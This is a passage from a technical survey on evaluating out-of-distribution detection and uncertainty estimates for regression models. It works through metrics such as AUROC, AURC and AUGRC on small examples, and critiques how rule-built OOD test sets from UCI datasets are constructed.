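| B: error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Detector A ranks every OOD input above every ID input but ranks the OOD inputs in reverse order of error, so its highest score goes to an input with an error of only 1. Detector B mixes OOD and ID inputs but ranks them perfectly by error.

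### Separating OOD from ID inputs

Pairing each OOD input with each ID input gives 16 pairs. Detector A ranks the OOD input higher in all 16, so its AUROC is 1. For B, the OOD input in third place outranks two ID inputs, the one in fifth place outranks three, and the last two outrank four each. B therefore ranks the OOD input higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.81. This calculation doesn't use the errors.

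With only four OOD inputs, a 95% detection rate means catching all four. A does this without a false alarm, so its FPR95 is 0%. B has to flag everything from third place up, which includes two of the four ID inputs, so its FPR95 is 50%. A single input can change FPR95 a lot. If B had ranked its third-place OOD input just below the two largest errors instead, its FPR95 would be 25%.

The area under the precision-recall curve is another common summary. Recall is the detection rate, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD. If a share $\pi$ of the test inputs is OOD, then

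$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{detection rate}}{\pi\cdot\text{detection rate}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

One standard way to compute the area is to average the precision at each OOD input, going down from the highest score. For B the values are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, which average 0.85. If the test set contained ten copies of each ID input, only 9% of it would be OOD. B's AUROC would still be 0.81, but the precisions would become 1, 1, 3/13 and 4/24, and the area would fall to 0.60. The chance level would also fall, from 0.5 to 0.09, because random flagging has a precision of $\pi$. So precision-recall areas from two benchmarks are comparable only if both have the same share of OOD inputs. If a benchmark's share matches the one in deployment, precision is useful because an operator can use it to estimate what fraction of alarms will be real.

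Some people instead report the correlation between the score and a label that is 1 for OOD inputs and 0 for ID inputs. This correlation also depends on $\pi$. For the two normal distributions from the previous section, with means 0 and 2, using the input itself as the score gives an AUROC of 0.92 for any $\pi$, but the Pearson correlation is 0.71 if half the inputs are OOD and 0.40 if 5% are. Taking the logarithm of the score also changes the Pearson correlation, although the detector's decisions stay the same.

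Using ranks fixes the problem with logarithms but not the dependence on $\pi$. For a large test set without tied scores, the rank correlation with the label is approximately

$$\rho \approx (2\cdot\text{AUROC}-1)\sqrt{3\pi(1-\pi)}$$

A perfect detector's correlation with a 0/1 label is therefore only 0.87 when half the test inputs are OOD and 0.38 when 5% are. A reader who sees 0.38 would probably think the detector was poor. AUROC contains the same information without this problem, so there is little reason to report the correlation.

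### The risk curve and its area

For the second test, sort the $N$ test inputs by score, lowest first, and write $e_{(1)},\dots,e_{(N)}$ for the errors in that order. If the system answers on the first $k$ inputs, its prediction rate is $k/N$ (many papers call this "coverage"). Its selective risk is the mean error among those $k$:

$$R_k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_{(i)}$$

Plotting $R_k$ against $k/N$ gives the risk curve. Work on classifiers usually counts each error as 0 or 1, but *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk with a general loss function, so absolute error fits without any change. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average over all prediction rates:

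$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k$$

For the eight inputs the steps are:

| Inputs answered | A: sum of errors | A: mean error | B: sum of errors | B: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.00 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 17 | 3.40 | 7 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 25 | 4.17 | 11 | 1.83 |
| 7 | 27 | 3.86 | 19 | 2.71 |
| 8 | 28 | 3.50 | 28 | 3.50 |

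At a prediction rate of one half, the mean error is 2 with A and 1.25 with B. The eight means add up to 20.26 for A and 13.70 for B, and dividing by eight gives AURCs of 2.53 and 1.71. Lower AURC is better, so B is clearly the better detector by this measure, despite its lower AUROC.

A performs worse at high prediction rates than one would expect from its AURC. Without any detector, the mean error is 3.5. If the system refuses only the input that A scores highest, the mean error of the remaining answers rises to 3.86, and if it refuses the top two, to 4.17. Refusing three of the eight inputs lowers the mean only to 3.4. A detector with a perfect AUROC can therefore raise a system's mean error at the thresholds most people would want to use.

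### Generalized risk

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to errors on the inputs with the lowest scores. An error in place $j$ enters every $R_k$ from $k=j$ onwards, so its weight in the AURC is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=j}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$$

With 1,000 test inputs, an error in first place counts about 11 times as much as the same error in 500th place. Traub and colleagues show the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. One method classified images more accurately and ranked failures better than a method based on Monte Carlo dropout, but had a worse AURC. This happened because a few of the first method's 446 failures, on ambiguous or mislabeled images, had very low scores. A regression test set can have the same problem if an otherwise ordinary input has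 a wrongly recorded outcome.

Their alternative, the generalized risk, divides by all $N$ inputs instead of the $k$ answered ones. Its area is the AUGRC:

$$G_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_{(i)},\qquad \text{AUGRC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}G_k$$

An error in place $j$ now has weight $(N-j+1)/N^2$. The weight falls linearly with $j$, so an error in first place counts only about twice as much as one in 500th place out of 1,000. For the eight inputs, the running sums in the table add up to 112 for A and 76 for B. Dividing by $N^2 = 64$ gives AUGRCs of 1.75 and 1.19.

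The AUGRC is the average error per input submitted, where a refused input counts as an error of zero and the threshold is set at the score of a randomly chosen test input.

AURC and AUGRC can disagree about which detector is better. Suppose a detector C orders the errors 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 8, 9. It correctly puts the two largest errors last but reverses the order of the other six. C's AURC is 2.75, worse than A's 2.53, but its AUGRC is 1.48, better than A's 1.75. About half of C's AURC comes from the error of 4 in first place.

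For a classifier, where each error is 0 or 1, Traub and colleagues derive a formula that separates the two things AUGRC depends on. With accuracy $a$, and $\text{AUROC}_f$ for the probability that a random failure has a higher score than a random success,

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

The second term is what remains when the sorting is perfect. Improving either the accuracy or the sorting always lowers the total, which isn't true of AURC. The formula and its upper limit of ½ don't hold for absolute errors, and A's 1.75 is well above that limit. Both hold again if errors above a chosen tolerance count as failures. With a tolerance of 2, $\text{AUROC}_f$ is 0.6 for A and 1 for B.

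Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six image-classification datasets. Traub and colleagues expect AURC's overweighting to get worse when errors can take many values, as in regression, but they tested only classifiers. The argument about the weights still applies to any loss, so AUGRC is better for comparing detectors over all thresholds. However, selective risk is the right measure for telling a user how accurate the system will be at one chosen threshold, because the user sees only the answers the system gives.

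### The gap to the ideal order

Both areas fall when the predictor improves, even if the detector stays the same. If every error in the example were half as large, A's AURC would drop from 2.53 to 1.27. This is well below B's 1.71 with the original predictor, although A would still sort the errors as badly as before.

A partial remedy is to subtract the area of the ideal order, from the smallest error to the largest. B's order happens to be ideal here, so the ideal AURC is 1.71. B's gap is 0 and A's is 0.82. But the gap also halves if every error halves. Traub and colleagues cite earlier findings that it depends on accuracy for classifiers too. Dividing by the gap between a random order and the ideal one removes the scale:

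$$\frac{\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}^*}{\bar e-\text{AURC}^*}$$

Here $\text{AURC}^*$ is the ideal area and $\bar e$ is the mean error over all inputs, which is also the expected AURC of a random order. The result is 0 for ideal sorting and 1 for random sorting. For A it is 0.82/1.79, or 0.46, and halving the errors doesn't change it. Traub and colleagues point out that rescaling doesn't change AURC's weights, so it is worth rescaling AUGRC in the same way. A random order of the eight inputs has an expected AUGRC of 1.97, which gives A a scaled gap of 0.56/0.78, or 0.72, so A's sorting is much closer to random when measured by AUGRC than by AURC.

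Researchers use a similar subtraction in optical flow, a regression task in which a network predicts how far each pixel moves between two video frames. In *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow*, Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues (2018) remove the pixels with the highest predicted uncertainty step by step and plot the mean error of the rest. This "sparsification" plot is the risk curve read from right to left. They then subtract the curve obtained by removing the pixels with the largest true errors first. The difference is the sparsification error, and the area under it is called AUSE. Since they first divide all errors by the overall mean error, the AUSE for detector A would be 0.82/3.5, or 0.23.

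Their results show why the gap and the error need separate columns. On rendered scenes from an animated film, an older method called ProbFlow made more accurate predictions than one of their networks, with an average error of 1.87 pixels against 2.58. But the network's uncertainty was a better indication of which predictions were bad, with an AUSE of 0.117 against 0.162 for ProbFlow.

The curves can be divided by the mean error of each image or by the mean error of the whole dataset. Ilg and colleagues normally divide per image and then average the curves. They warn that this counts an easy image as much as a hard one, and that a very large error in one image can count the same as a tiny error in another. When they divided by the mean error of the whole dataset, their two best methods did slightly worse than other ensembles at the highest uncertainties, but the method with the lowest AUSE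 stayed the same. Anyone reporting a benchmark needs to state which version they used.

It is safest to compare detectors using the same predictor. *PDC-Net+* (2021), which presents a network for matching points between images, tests several uncertainty measures on one flow model and notes that the curves and the ideal are then directly comparable. If the predictors differ, even the scaled gap can change, because it depends on the spread of the errors as well as their size.

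Comparing areas also doesn't show whether the curves cross. On the KITTI dataset, the curve for *U²Flow* (2026), a more recent flow method, is closer to the ideal than the curve for PDC-Net+ over most of the range, but PDC-Net+ does slightly better when only a small share of pixels is removed. For a system that can refuse only 5% of its inputs, the start of the curve matters more than the total area.

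### Retention curves

In *Shifts*, a benchmark of real distribution shifts, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) assume that a person supplies the true outcome whenever the model declines to answer. They replace predictions with true outcomes, starting with the most uncertain, and plot the mean error over the whole dataset against the share of predictions kept. A replaced prediction has an error of zero, so this is the generalized risk curve, as Traub and colleagues observe. The area under the curve is the AUGRC, which *Shifts* calls by the older name R-AUC. *Shifts 2.0* (2022) uses the same curve and name.

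Malinin and colleagues intend R-AUC to reward both accurate predictions and informative scores, so an R-AUC alone doesn't show how much each contributed. On their temperature-forecasting task, a single model has an R-AUC of 2.32 and an ensemble of ten has 1.34. The single model's area is larger than its mean absolute error, so the areas must refer to squared error. The models' root-mean-square errors are 2.16 and 2.00 degrees, which give mean squared errors of about 4.67 and 4.00. Ordering the inputs at random would give areas of half those values, or 2.33 and 2.00. The single model's predicted variance therefore sorted the squared errors hardly better than chance. About a third of the ensemble's advantage comes from its better predictions, since a gap of 0.33 would remain even if both models ordered their inputs at random.

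Malinin and colleagues recognise two weaknesses of the curve. If most errors are of similar size, the area depends mainly on the predictor. And at low prediction rates, noise in the outcomes dominates the errors that remain. To get around this they set a tolerance, for example one degree, and call a prediction acceptable if its error is within it. For the $k$ inputs with the lowest scores they calculate precision $P_k$, the share that is acceptable, and recall $Q_k$, the share of all acceptable predictions that are among the $k$. They combine the two as

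$$F1_k=\frac{2P_kQ_k}{P_k+Q_k}$$

and plot this against the prediction rate. With a tolerance of 2, five of the eight predictions in the example are acceptable. At a prediction rate of one half, A has three of them among its four answers, so its F1 is 0.67. B has four, and its F1 is 0.89.

The area under the F1 curve has a serious flaw, which Traub and colleagues identify: beyond a certain point it falls as the predictor gets better. If a share $a$ of the predictions is acceptable and the detector sorts them perfectly, the area works out at

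$$2a\left[1+\log\frac{1+a}{4a}\right]$$

This peaks at about 0.71 when $a$ is 0.56 and is only 0.61 when every prediction is acceptable. The measure is usable for comparing detectors on one predictor with a fixed tolerance, but not for comparing predictors.

### Rank correlation with error

A simpler summary is Spearman's rank correlation between score and error, which *U²Flow* reports alongside AUSE. It is the Pearson correlation between the ranks of the scores and the ranks of the errors, with tied errors given their average rank. In the example, it is 0.27 for A and 0.97 for B. B falls short of 1 only because some errors are tied and its scores are not.

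The rank correlation has no units, needs no tolerance and doesn't change if the predictor's errors all double. But it ignores how large the errors are. If the error of 9 were 900, the rank correlation would be the same, although missing that input would be much worse. Swapping two nearly equal errors lowers it as much as swapping two very different ones that are the same number of ranks apart. It works best alongside AUGRC. If a detector does well on one and badly on the other, the reason is usually a few large errors.

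### Interval coverage after selection

Many regression models give an interval along with the prediction, such as 31 to 38 years, with the claim that it contains the true outcome 90% of the time. Interval coverage is the share of true outcomes that actually fall inside. After selection, one computes it only on the $k$ inputs answered:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\{L_{(i)}\le y_{(i)}\le U_{(i)}\}$$

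where $L$ and $U$ are the ends of each interval. Suppose every interval in the example extends 2 years to either side of the prediction. The intervals contain the true outcome for five of the eight inputs, or 62.5%. If the system answers on half the inputs, interval coverage rises to 75% with A and 100% with B.

The sorting measures can't replace this check. Gustafsson and colleagues point out that a model can sort its errors perfectly and still underestimate all of them. Suppose each interval in the example extends half of the true error to either side of the prediction. Sorting the inputs by interval width then gives the ideal order, so the sparsification error is zero, but no interval contains the true outcome. Doubling every width would raise coverage to 100% without changing the order.

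A model can raise its interval coverage without becoming more useful, by making its intervals very wide or refusing almost every input. Coverage should therefore be reported with the average interval width and the prediction rate. Refusing many inputs doesn't guarantee much improvement in coverage, however. On heart-chamber volumes, Gustafsson and colleagues found that refusing 29% of inputs raised coverage only from about 73% to 75%. Overall coverage can also hide a failure on OOD inputs. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, 98% coverage on ID inputs and 82% on OOD inputs average to 90%, which would exactly meet a 90% target.

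### Choices that change the ranking

The choice of loss can decide which detector wins. With absolute error, A's AURC was better than C's, at 2.53 against 2.75. With squared error, C's is better, at 10.56 against 12.98, because C catches the two largest errors, 8 and 9. These make up 84% of the total squared error but only 61% of the total absolute error. Squared error is appropriate if one large miss is worse than many small ones. Otherwise absolute error is a safer default, since a few extreme outcomes influence it less.

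AURC also depends on the units of the outcome. Converting a temperature task from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every AURC by 1.8, or by 3.24 if the loss is squared error. In the benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues, typical outcomes range from about 1.6 for an index of household wealth to over 1,000 for a count of pixels. An average AURC over such datasets would depend almost entirely on the pixel counts. The scaled gap avoids this problem because it has no units.

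Ranks also avoid this problem. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares detectors for image classifiers by their rank on each dataset, because raw AURC and AUGRC values differ markedly between datasets even in classification. It groups detectors that a statistical test can't distinguish. Ranks don't show how large the difference between two detectors is, so the study also reports regret, the difference in AUGRC between the best detector on a recommended shortlist and the best detector available. In regression, regret would again have units, so one would have to divide it by the gap between random and ideal sorting before averaging.

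The share of OOD inputs affects the error measures as well as the precision-recall area. With ten copies of each ID input, the AURCs of A and B become 1.33 and 1.27. The difference shrinks from 0.82 to 0.06 because OOD errors are now a small part of the total. A test set that is half OOD can make the choice of detector look far more important than it would be in a system that rarely receives shifted inputs. Benchmarks should report the share of OOD inputs and, ideally, results for more than one share.

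Tied scores are a smaller problem, but they can make a useless detector look good. A model whose intervals all have the same width gives every input the same score. If the code leaves tied inputs in file order, and the file lists ID inputs first, this score will appear to separate ID from OOD inputs perfectly. Averaging the metric over random orders of the tied inputs prevents this.

Finally, if an OOD set has no true outcomes, such as landscapes for an age predictor, a benchmark can compute AUROC, FPR95 and precision, but none of the error measures. Assigning each landscape an error by hand would make the AURC depend on the number chosen, and a large enough number would turn it into another test of separating the sources. It is therefore more honest to report the results separately. For example, at a threshold that accepts 95% of the ID inputs, a benchmark can report the mean error on all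 accepted inputs with true outcomes, and the share of landscapes accepted.

### Reporting both kinds of measure

The conflict between A and B also occurs in real data. For the temperature task, Malinin and colleagues compared three scores from the same ensemble. The first, total variance, includes the predicted noise. The other two measure only disagreement among members, one as the variance of their predicted means and the other as the average divergence between pairs of their predicted distributions.

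| Score | AUROC, shifted against familiar | Area under the F1 curve |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Variance of the means | 0.783 | 0.498 |
| Pairwise divergence | 0.799 | 0.504 |

Pairwise divergence is best at detecting shifted inputs, and total variance is best at finding unacceptable predictions. The ranking also reverses this way on the development set and in predicting the type of precipitation. This fits the earlier distinction between noise and ignorance, since noise causes errors on familiar inputs too. However, the F1 areas are close, and the comparison covers only ensembles of one type of model.

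Their results for predicting vehicle movement are more extreme. The uncertainty of an ensemble of five networks had an AUROC of only 0.52 for separating shifted scenes from familiar ones. But its R-AUC was 10.6, whereas a random order would have given about 33, half the average loss. The uncertainty is therefore a good guide to which predictions will be bad, though it would seem worthless if judged by AUROC alone.

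Malinin and colleagues conclude that testing robustness and uncertainty separately splits a single problem in two, because source labels don't separate a model's good predictions from its bad ones. This is a strong argument against reporting AUROC alone but a weaker one for reporting a single joint number, since R-AUC by itself couldn't show that the single temperature model's scores were close to random.

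Dropping AUROC would also lose information. If the shifts in the test set are mild, a score that tracks only noise can win on the error measures, and a user couldn't tell from its AURC that it can't recognise unfamiliar inputs. And if a detector uses only the inputs, its AUROC, unlike its AURC, stays the same when the predictor is replaced.

A reasonable minimum is to report AUROC for every OOD set and, wherever true outcomes exist, AUGRC in absolute error with its ideal and random values. The mean error at one or two prediction rates, fixed in advance, makes the result concrete. Malinin and colleagues use 95%, on the grounds that their applications shouldn't reject more than 5% of inputs. The other measures are for more specific questions:

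| Question | Measure | True outcomes needed? | Report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score separate shifted inputs from familiar ones? | AUROC | No | How the benchmark assigned the labels |
| How many false alarms come with catching nearly all shifted inputs? | FPR95, with OOD as the positive class | No | Number of OOD inputs |
| What share of alarms will be real? | Precision, or its area | No | Share of OOD inputs |
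| How accurate are the answers at the threshold in use? | Selective risk | Yes | Prediction rate |
| Which detector sorts one predictor's errors best over all thresholds? | AUGRC | Yes | Ideal and random values, loss, share of OOD inputs |
| How good is the sorting on datasets with different units? | Scaled gap to the ideal order | Yes | Mean error of each predictor |
| Do higher scores go with larger errors, whatever their size? | Spearman's rank correlation | Yes | AUGRC |
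| Do the intervals contain the outcome as often as stated? | Interval coverage on answered inputs | Yes | Prediction rate and interval width |

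## Test sets made by rule from a single dataset

A designer with only one regression dataset can build an OOD test set from it by altering rows, inventing new ones or withholding some from training. *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification* (2023) notes that few studies had tested uncertainty on shifted regression data. Several of those it lists used altered tables from the UCI repository, a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. Each row in these tables holds a few measurements, such as the ingredients of a concrete mix, and a number to predict, such as the concrete's strength.

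A rule makes the labels exact and easy to produce, but it also leaves a regular pattern in the OOD rows. A crude detector that responds to this pattern can reach a high AUROC without using the predictor. For most of these rules, simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of that AUROC.

### Added noise

*Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (Franke, Förster and colleagues, 2026) made OOD rows for ten UCI datasets by adding noise to real rows. For a feature with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise has mean $4\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sigma/2$, so every feature moves up by about four standard deviations.

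They used these rows to test activation coverage, a post-hoc detector first developed for classifiers. It gives each neuron, with output $z$, an activation state

$$\hat z = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(z\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\right)$$

where $L$ measures how far the network's output is from a neutral one. In a classifier, the neutral output is an equal probability for every class. For regression, Franke and colleagues replace it with the average output on familiar data. The detector builds a histogram of each neuron's states on familiar data, and an input gets a high score if its states fall in bins that familiar data rarely fill.

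The comparison included an ensemble of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes, both scored by the standard deviation of the predictions. Franke and colleagues measured the correlation between each score and a label of 0 for real rows and 1 for altered ones. Activation coverage had the highest correlation on six of the ten datasets. They then correlated the scores with the squared errors on unaltered test rows, and activation coverage had the weakest correlation of the three on seven datasets. They take this as a sign that the score responds specifically to OOD inputs. That is a fair reading, though activation coverage was the only detector whose settings they tuned on OOD rows made the same way as those in the test.

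The larger problem is that the test is very easy. According to the paper, a feature with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ ends up with mean $\mu+4\sigma$ and standard deviation $1.5\sigma$. If both distributions are normal, then using one feature's raw value as the score gives

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{1+1.5^2}}\right)=\Phi(2.22)\approx 0.99$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The stated spread is actually a little too wide. Noise that is independent of the feature would give $\sqrt{1+0.25}\,\sigma$, or about $1.12\sigma$, and the AUROC would be higher still.

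Averaging ten independent features keeps the distance of four standard deviations but divides the spread by $\sqrt{10}$. The AUROC becomes $\Phi(7.0)$, so the average ranks about one pair in a trillion the wrong way round. Real features are correlated, so averaging helps less, but a single feature is nearly enough to separate the real rows from the altered ones anyway. The paper's own measure is correlation with the label, which is 0.84 for one feature and 0.98 for the average of ten when there are equal numbers of real and altered rows. A detector with a correlation below 0.84 on such data does worse than a single feature.

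Some altered rows could not occur in real data. For example, a column that is 0 for half the rows and 1 for the other half has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the recipe turns its values into numbers near 2 and 3. Checking each column against its minimum and maximum would catch all of these values. Also, nobody has mixed the concrete that the altered rows describe and measured its strength, so these rows have no true outcomes and the error measures can't be used.

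*Why have a Unified Predictive Uncertainty?* (2020) puts noise with mean 6 and standard deviation 2 into only two randomly chosen features. If the features are standardised, using the value of an altered feature as the score again gives an AUROC of about 0.99. The detector isn't told which features changed, but scoring each row by its largest standardised value removes most of that difficulty.

### Uniform samples from a box

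A range check cannot detect OOD rows that stay within the range of the data. Pequignot, Yeganehparast and colleagues (2020) made such rows in *Implicit Variational Inference* by drawing each feature independently and uniformly between its minimum and maximum in the dataset. They used 1,000 of these points for each of nine UCI datasets. The paper is an earlier version of the one on diverse predictors from the first section.

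Their preferred method trains a small network that generates the weights of many predictors, and it scores an input by how widely their predictions spread. They compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of five and several approximate Bayesian methods by plotting the scores of training, test and box points. Dropout did not distinguish the box points from real rows. The ensemble distinguished them somewhat, as did Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that they treat as the reference on the smaller datasets, but only their own method separated the two groups clearly.

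However, this method needs an OOD distribution for training, and that distribution was the same box used for the test. Dropout and the ensemble had no such training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pequignot and colleagues trained a simpler family of predictors with the same objective and it failed. But the comparison doesn't show how the method would do on other kinds of unfamiliar inputs.

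Their results also show why ordinary test rows can't replace an OOD test. On Boston house prices, dropout had a lower root-mean-square error than the preferred method (3.40 against 4.33) and a much better log-likelihood, but it couldn't recognise the box points.

A crude detector does well on the box too. Suppose the features are independent and standard normal, and the box runs from −3 to 3 on each. The mean square of a feature is 1 in the data and $3^2/3=3$ in the box, so the mean squared distance from the centre is three times as large for box points. With $D$ features, the squared distance has mean $D$ and variance $2D$ in the data, and mean $3D$ and variance $7.2D$ in the box. Treating both sums as normal gives

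$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{2D}{\sqrt{9.2D}}\right)\approx\Phi\!\left(0.66\sqrt{D}\right)$$

This is about 0.91 for the four features of the power-plant dataset, 0.98 for ten features and above 0.99 for the sixteen features of the naval-propulsion dataset. Correlations between features make the test easier for a detector that models them. For example, in a table of heights and weights, the box would contain many people who are two metres tall and weigh 45 kilograms.

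The labels are doubtful when there are few features. With two features, one in nine box points has both within one standard deviation of the mean, where the data are densest. A detector that gives these points low scores is correct under the density rule, but the benchmark counts each one as a miss.

The difficulty also depends on the number of rows, because a larger sample contains more extreme values. For a normal feature, the expected range is about ±2.9 standard deviations with the 308 rows of the yacht dataset and ±4.2 with the 45,730 rows of the protein dataset. The mean squared distance for box points would then be 2.8 times that of the data for yacht and nearly 6 times for protein. Setting the box's edges at fixed percentiles, such as the 1st and 99th, would make it comparable across datasets, but some real rows would fall outside it.

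### Withheld regions of the input

Real rows withheld from training keep their true outcomes, so the error measures from the previous section all apply. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced a widely copied version, the gap split, in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*. They sort a dataset by one feature, remove the middle third of the rows as the test set, and train on the outer two thirds. They make one such split for each feature.

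The gap exposes a weakness that noise and boxes can miss. Consider a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Fix the weights into the hidden layer and let the output weights $w_i$ vary independently, as one common approximate Bayesian method assumes. If $h_i(x)$ is the output of hidden unit $i$ and $b$ is the constant term, the variance of the prediction is

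$$\text{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i \text{Var}[w_i]\,h_i(x)^2+\text{Var}[b]$$

Each $h_i(x)^2$ is a convex function of $x$, so their sum is convex too. Between two points, a convex function can't exceed the larger of its values at those points. This score can therefore never mark a gap as less certain than the data on both sides of it, however wide the gap. The same holds for Monte Carlo dropout on the hidden units of such a network, since randomly switching off unit $i$ also contributes a variance proportional to $h_i(x)^2$.

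Foong and colleagues measured log-likelihood on the withheld rows. On the power, protein and wine datasets, an ordinarily trained network was competitive with the Bayesian methods. On energy and naval, its log-likelihood was dozens or hundreds of nats (natural-log units) lower than that of the linearised Laplace approximation, which estimates uncertainty by treating the trained network as linear in its weights. With a normal predictive distribution, an error of ten predicted standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by 50 nats. *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (2019) found the same failures on energy and naval. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) also found the failure on naval and attributed it to the large differences between training and test rows.

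These results concern predictive distributions and don't show how well a score would rank withheld rows above familiar ones. They do suggest that many gaps are harmless. If an ordinary network predicts well across the gap, the withheld rows are OOD by source but familiar under the error rule. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) points out that a model needn't be less certain in a gap along a feature that doesn't help prediction. It therefore makes gaps only along features that correlate strongly with the outcome, such as the number of rooms for house prices and the amount of cement for concrete strength.

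*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) turns the gap split into a detection test on eight UCI datasets. It labels a withheld row "misfit" if the predictor's absolute error on it exceeds the 90th percentile of the errors on familiar rows, and it reports the AUROC for separating misfit rows from familiar ones. This excludes withheld rows that the predictor still handles well, but it makes the OOD set depend on the predictor, as error-based labels always do.

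The study also averages over ten splits per dataset, regardless of how many features the dataset has. The power-plant dataset has four features, so the same gaps recur two or three times and the ten results are far from ten independent tests. In the naval dataset, six of the sixteen features never get a gap.

Distance from the centre, the crude detector that did so well on the box, fails on a gap split. With ten independent standard normal features and the middle third of one of them withheld, the withheld rows tend to be slightly closer to the centre than the training rows. The detector's AUROC is then a little over 0.4, which is worse than chance. But a score that was simply higher near the centre would beat chance on every split of this kind, because the withheld rows always lie in the middle of some feature.

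Pairing each gap with its opposite prevents this. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023) projects the rows onto the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most, and cuts at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Its interpolation test trains on the two outer quarters and uses the middle half as OOD data, and its extrapolation test does the reverse. If the projected values are symmetric, a detector that scores rows by their distance from the median has an AUROC of exactly 1 on extrapolation and 0 on interpolation, which averages to 0.5, the same as chance.

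Cluster splits withhold whole groups of similar rows instead. *Improving Uncertainty Calibration via Prior Augmented Data* (2021) divides each UCI dataset into ten clusters and withholds clusters at random until the test set has at least 20% of the rows. It repeats this ten times, which matters because the withheld clusters may be far from the training data in one split and surrounded by it in another. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) makes only two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each row to the nearer of two centres. It trains on 90% of the more spread-out cluster and tests on 90% of the tighter one.

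A held-out cluster resembles a real subgroup more than a held-out range of one feature does. But k-means with k = 2 splits the data even if they form a single cloud, and nearly identical rows on opposite sides of the boundary then end up in different groups. A detector can't separate those rows without information about where the boundary is. The clustering also relies on distances between inputs, so the test may favour detectors that use the same distances. Clustering on one set of features and detecting on another would reduce this advantage.

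### Withheld ranges of the outcome

An outcome-range split withholds rows according to the number to be predicted. In *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) split California house prices, wine quality scores and the formula-generated Friedman dataset this way. They set a threshold on each dataset's outcome so that the OOD rows would differ in meaning from the ID rows. The next section covers Gustafsson and colleagues, who apply the same idea to images of cells and chairs.

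The detector in this study uses a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, in which each connection carries a flexible curve instead of a single weight. Training changes a curve only near the values that the training data contain. The detector compares a trained network with an untrained copy, and an input is suspicious if the two respond alike, because training has not touched the parts of the curves that it uses. Canevaro and colleagues applied this directly to the table's features, with no separate predictor, and compared it with nearest-neighbour distance:

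| Detector | California housing | Wine quality | Friedman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.687 | 0.687 | 0.673 |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold detector | 0.705 | 0.713 | 0.694 |

The differences are about two points of AUROC and have no error bars. On the Friedman data, the new detector's result also depends on the number of groups into which it divides the training rows. Its AUROC was 0.521 with one group, 0.642 with two and 0.638 with three, all below the nearest-neighbour result. It scored higher than nearest neighbour only with four groups.

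All of these AUROCs look poor, but an outcome-range split can have a ceiling well below 1. Suppose that $x$ and the noise $e$ are independent standard normal variables, that $y=x+e$, and that the benchmark labels a row OOD if $y>0$. A detector sees only $x$. The chance that a row is OOD is $\Phi(x)$, which rises with $x$, so no detector can do better than to use $x$ itself as the score. Writing $\varphi$ for the standard normal density, OOD rows have density $2\varphi(x)\Phi(x)$, and the share of ID rows below $x$ is $2\Phi(x)-\Phi(x)^2$. Substituting $u=\Phi(x)$ gives

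$$\text{AUROC}=\int_0^1 2u\,(2u-u^2)\,du=\frac43-\frac12=\frac56\approx 0.83$$

The missing sixth comes from noise in the outcome. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $y$ and the best prediction of it, and everything is normal, the ceiling for a split at the median is

$$\frac12+\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{\sqrt2}$$

The ceiling is 0.94 if the inputs explain 80% of the outcome's variance ($\rho^2=0.8$) and only 0.70 if they explain 20%.

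Even this ceiling is optimistic, because a detector can reach it only by using the fact that high values of $x$ go with the withheld outcomes. A detector that uses only the exact density of the training inputs, $2\varphi(x)\Phi(-x)$, would also flag very low values of $x$, which are rare in training but whose outcomes are not high on average. Its AUROC is about 0.71 by numerical integration. Reporting this number without the ceiling would make a perfect density model look like a weak detector.

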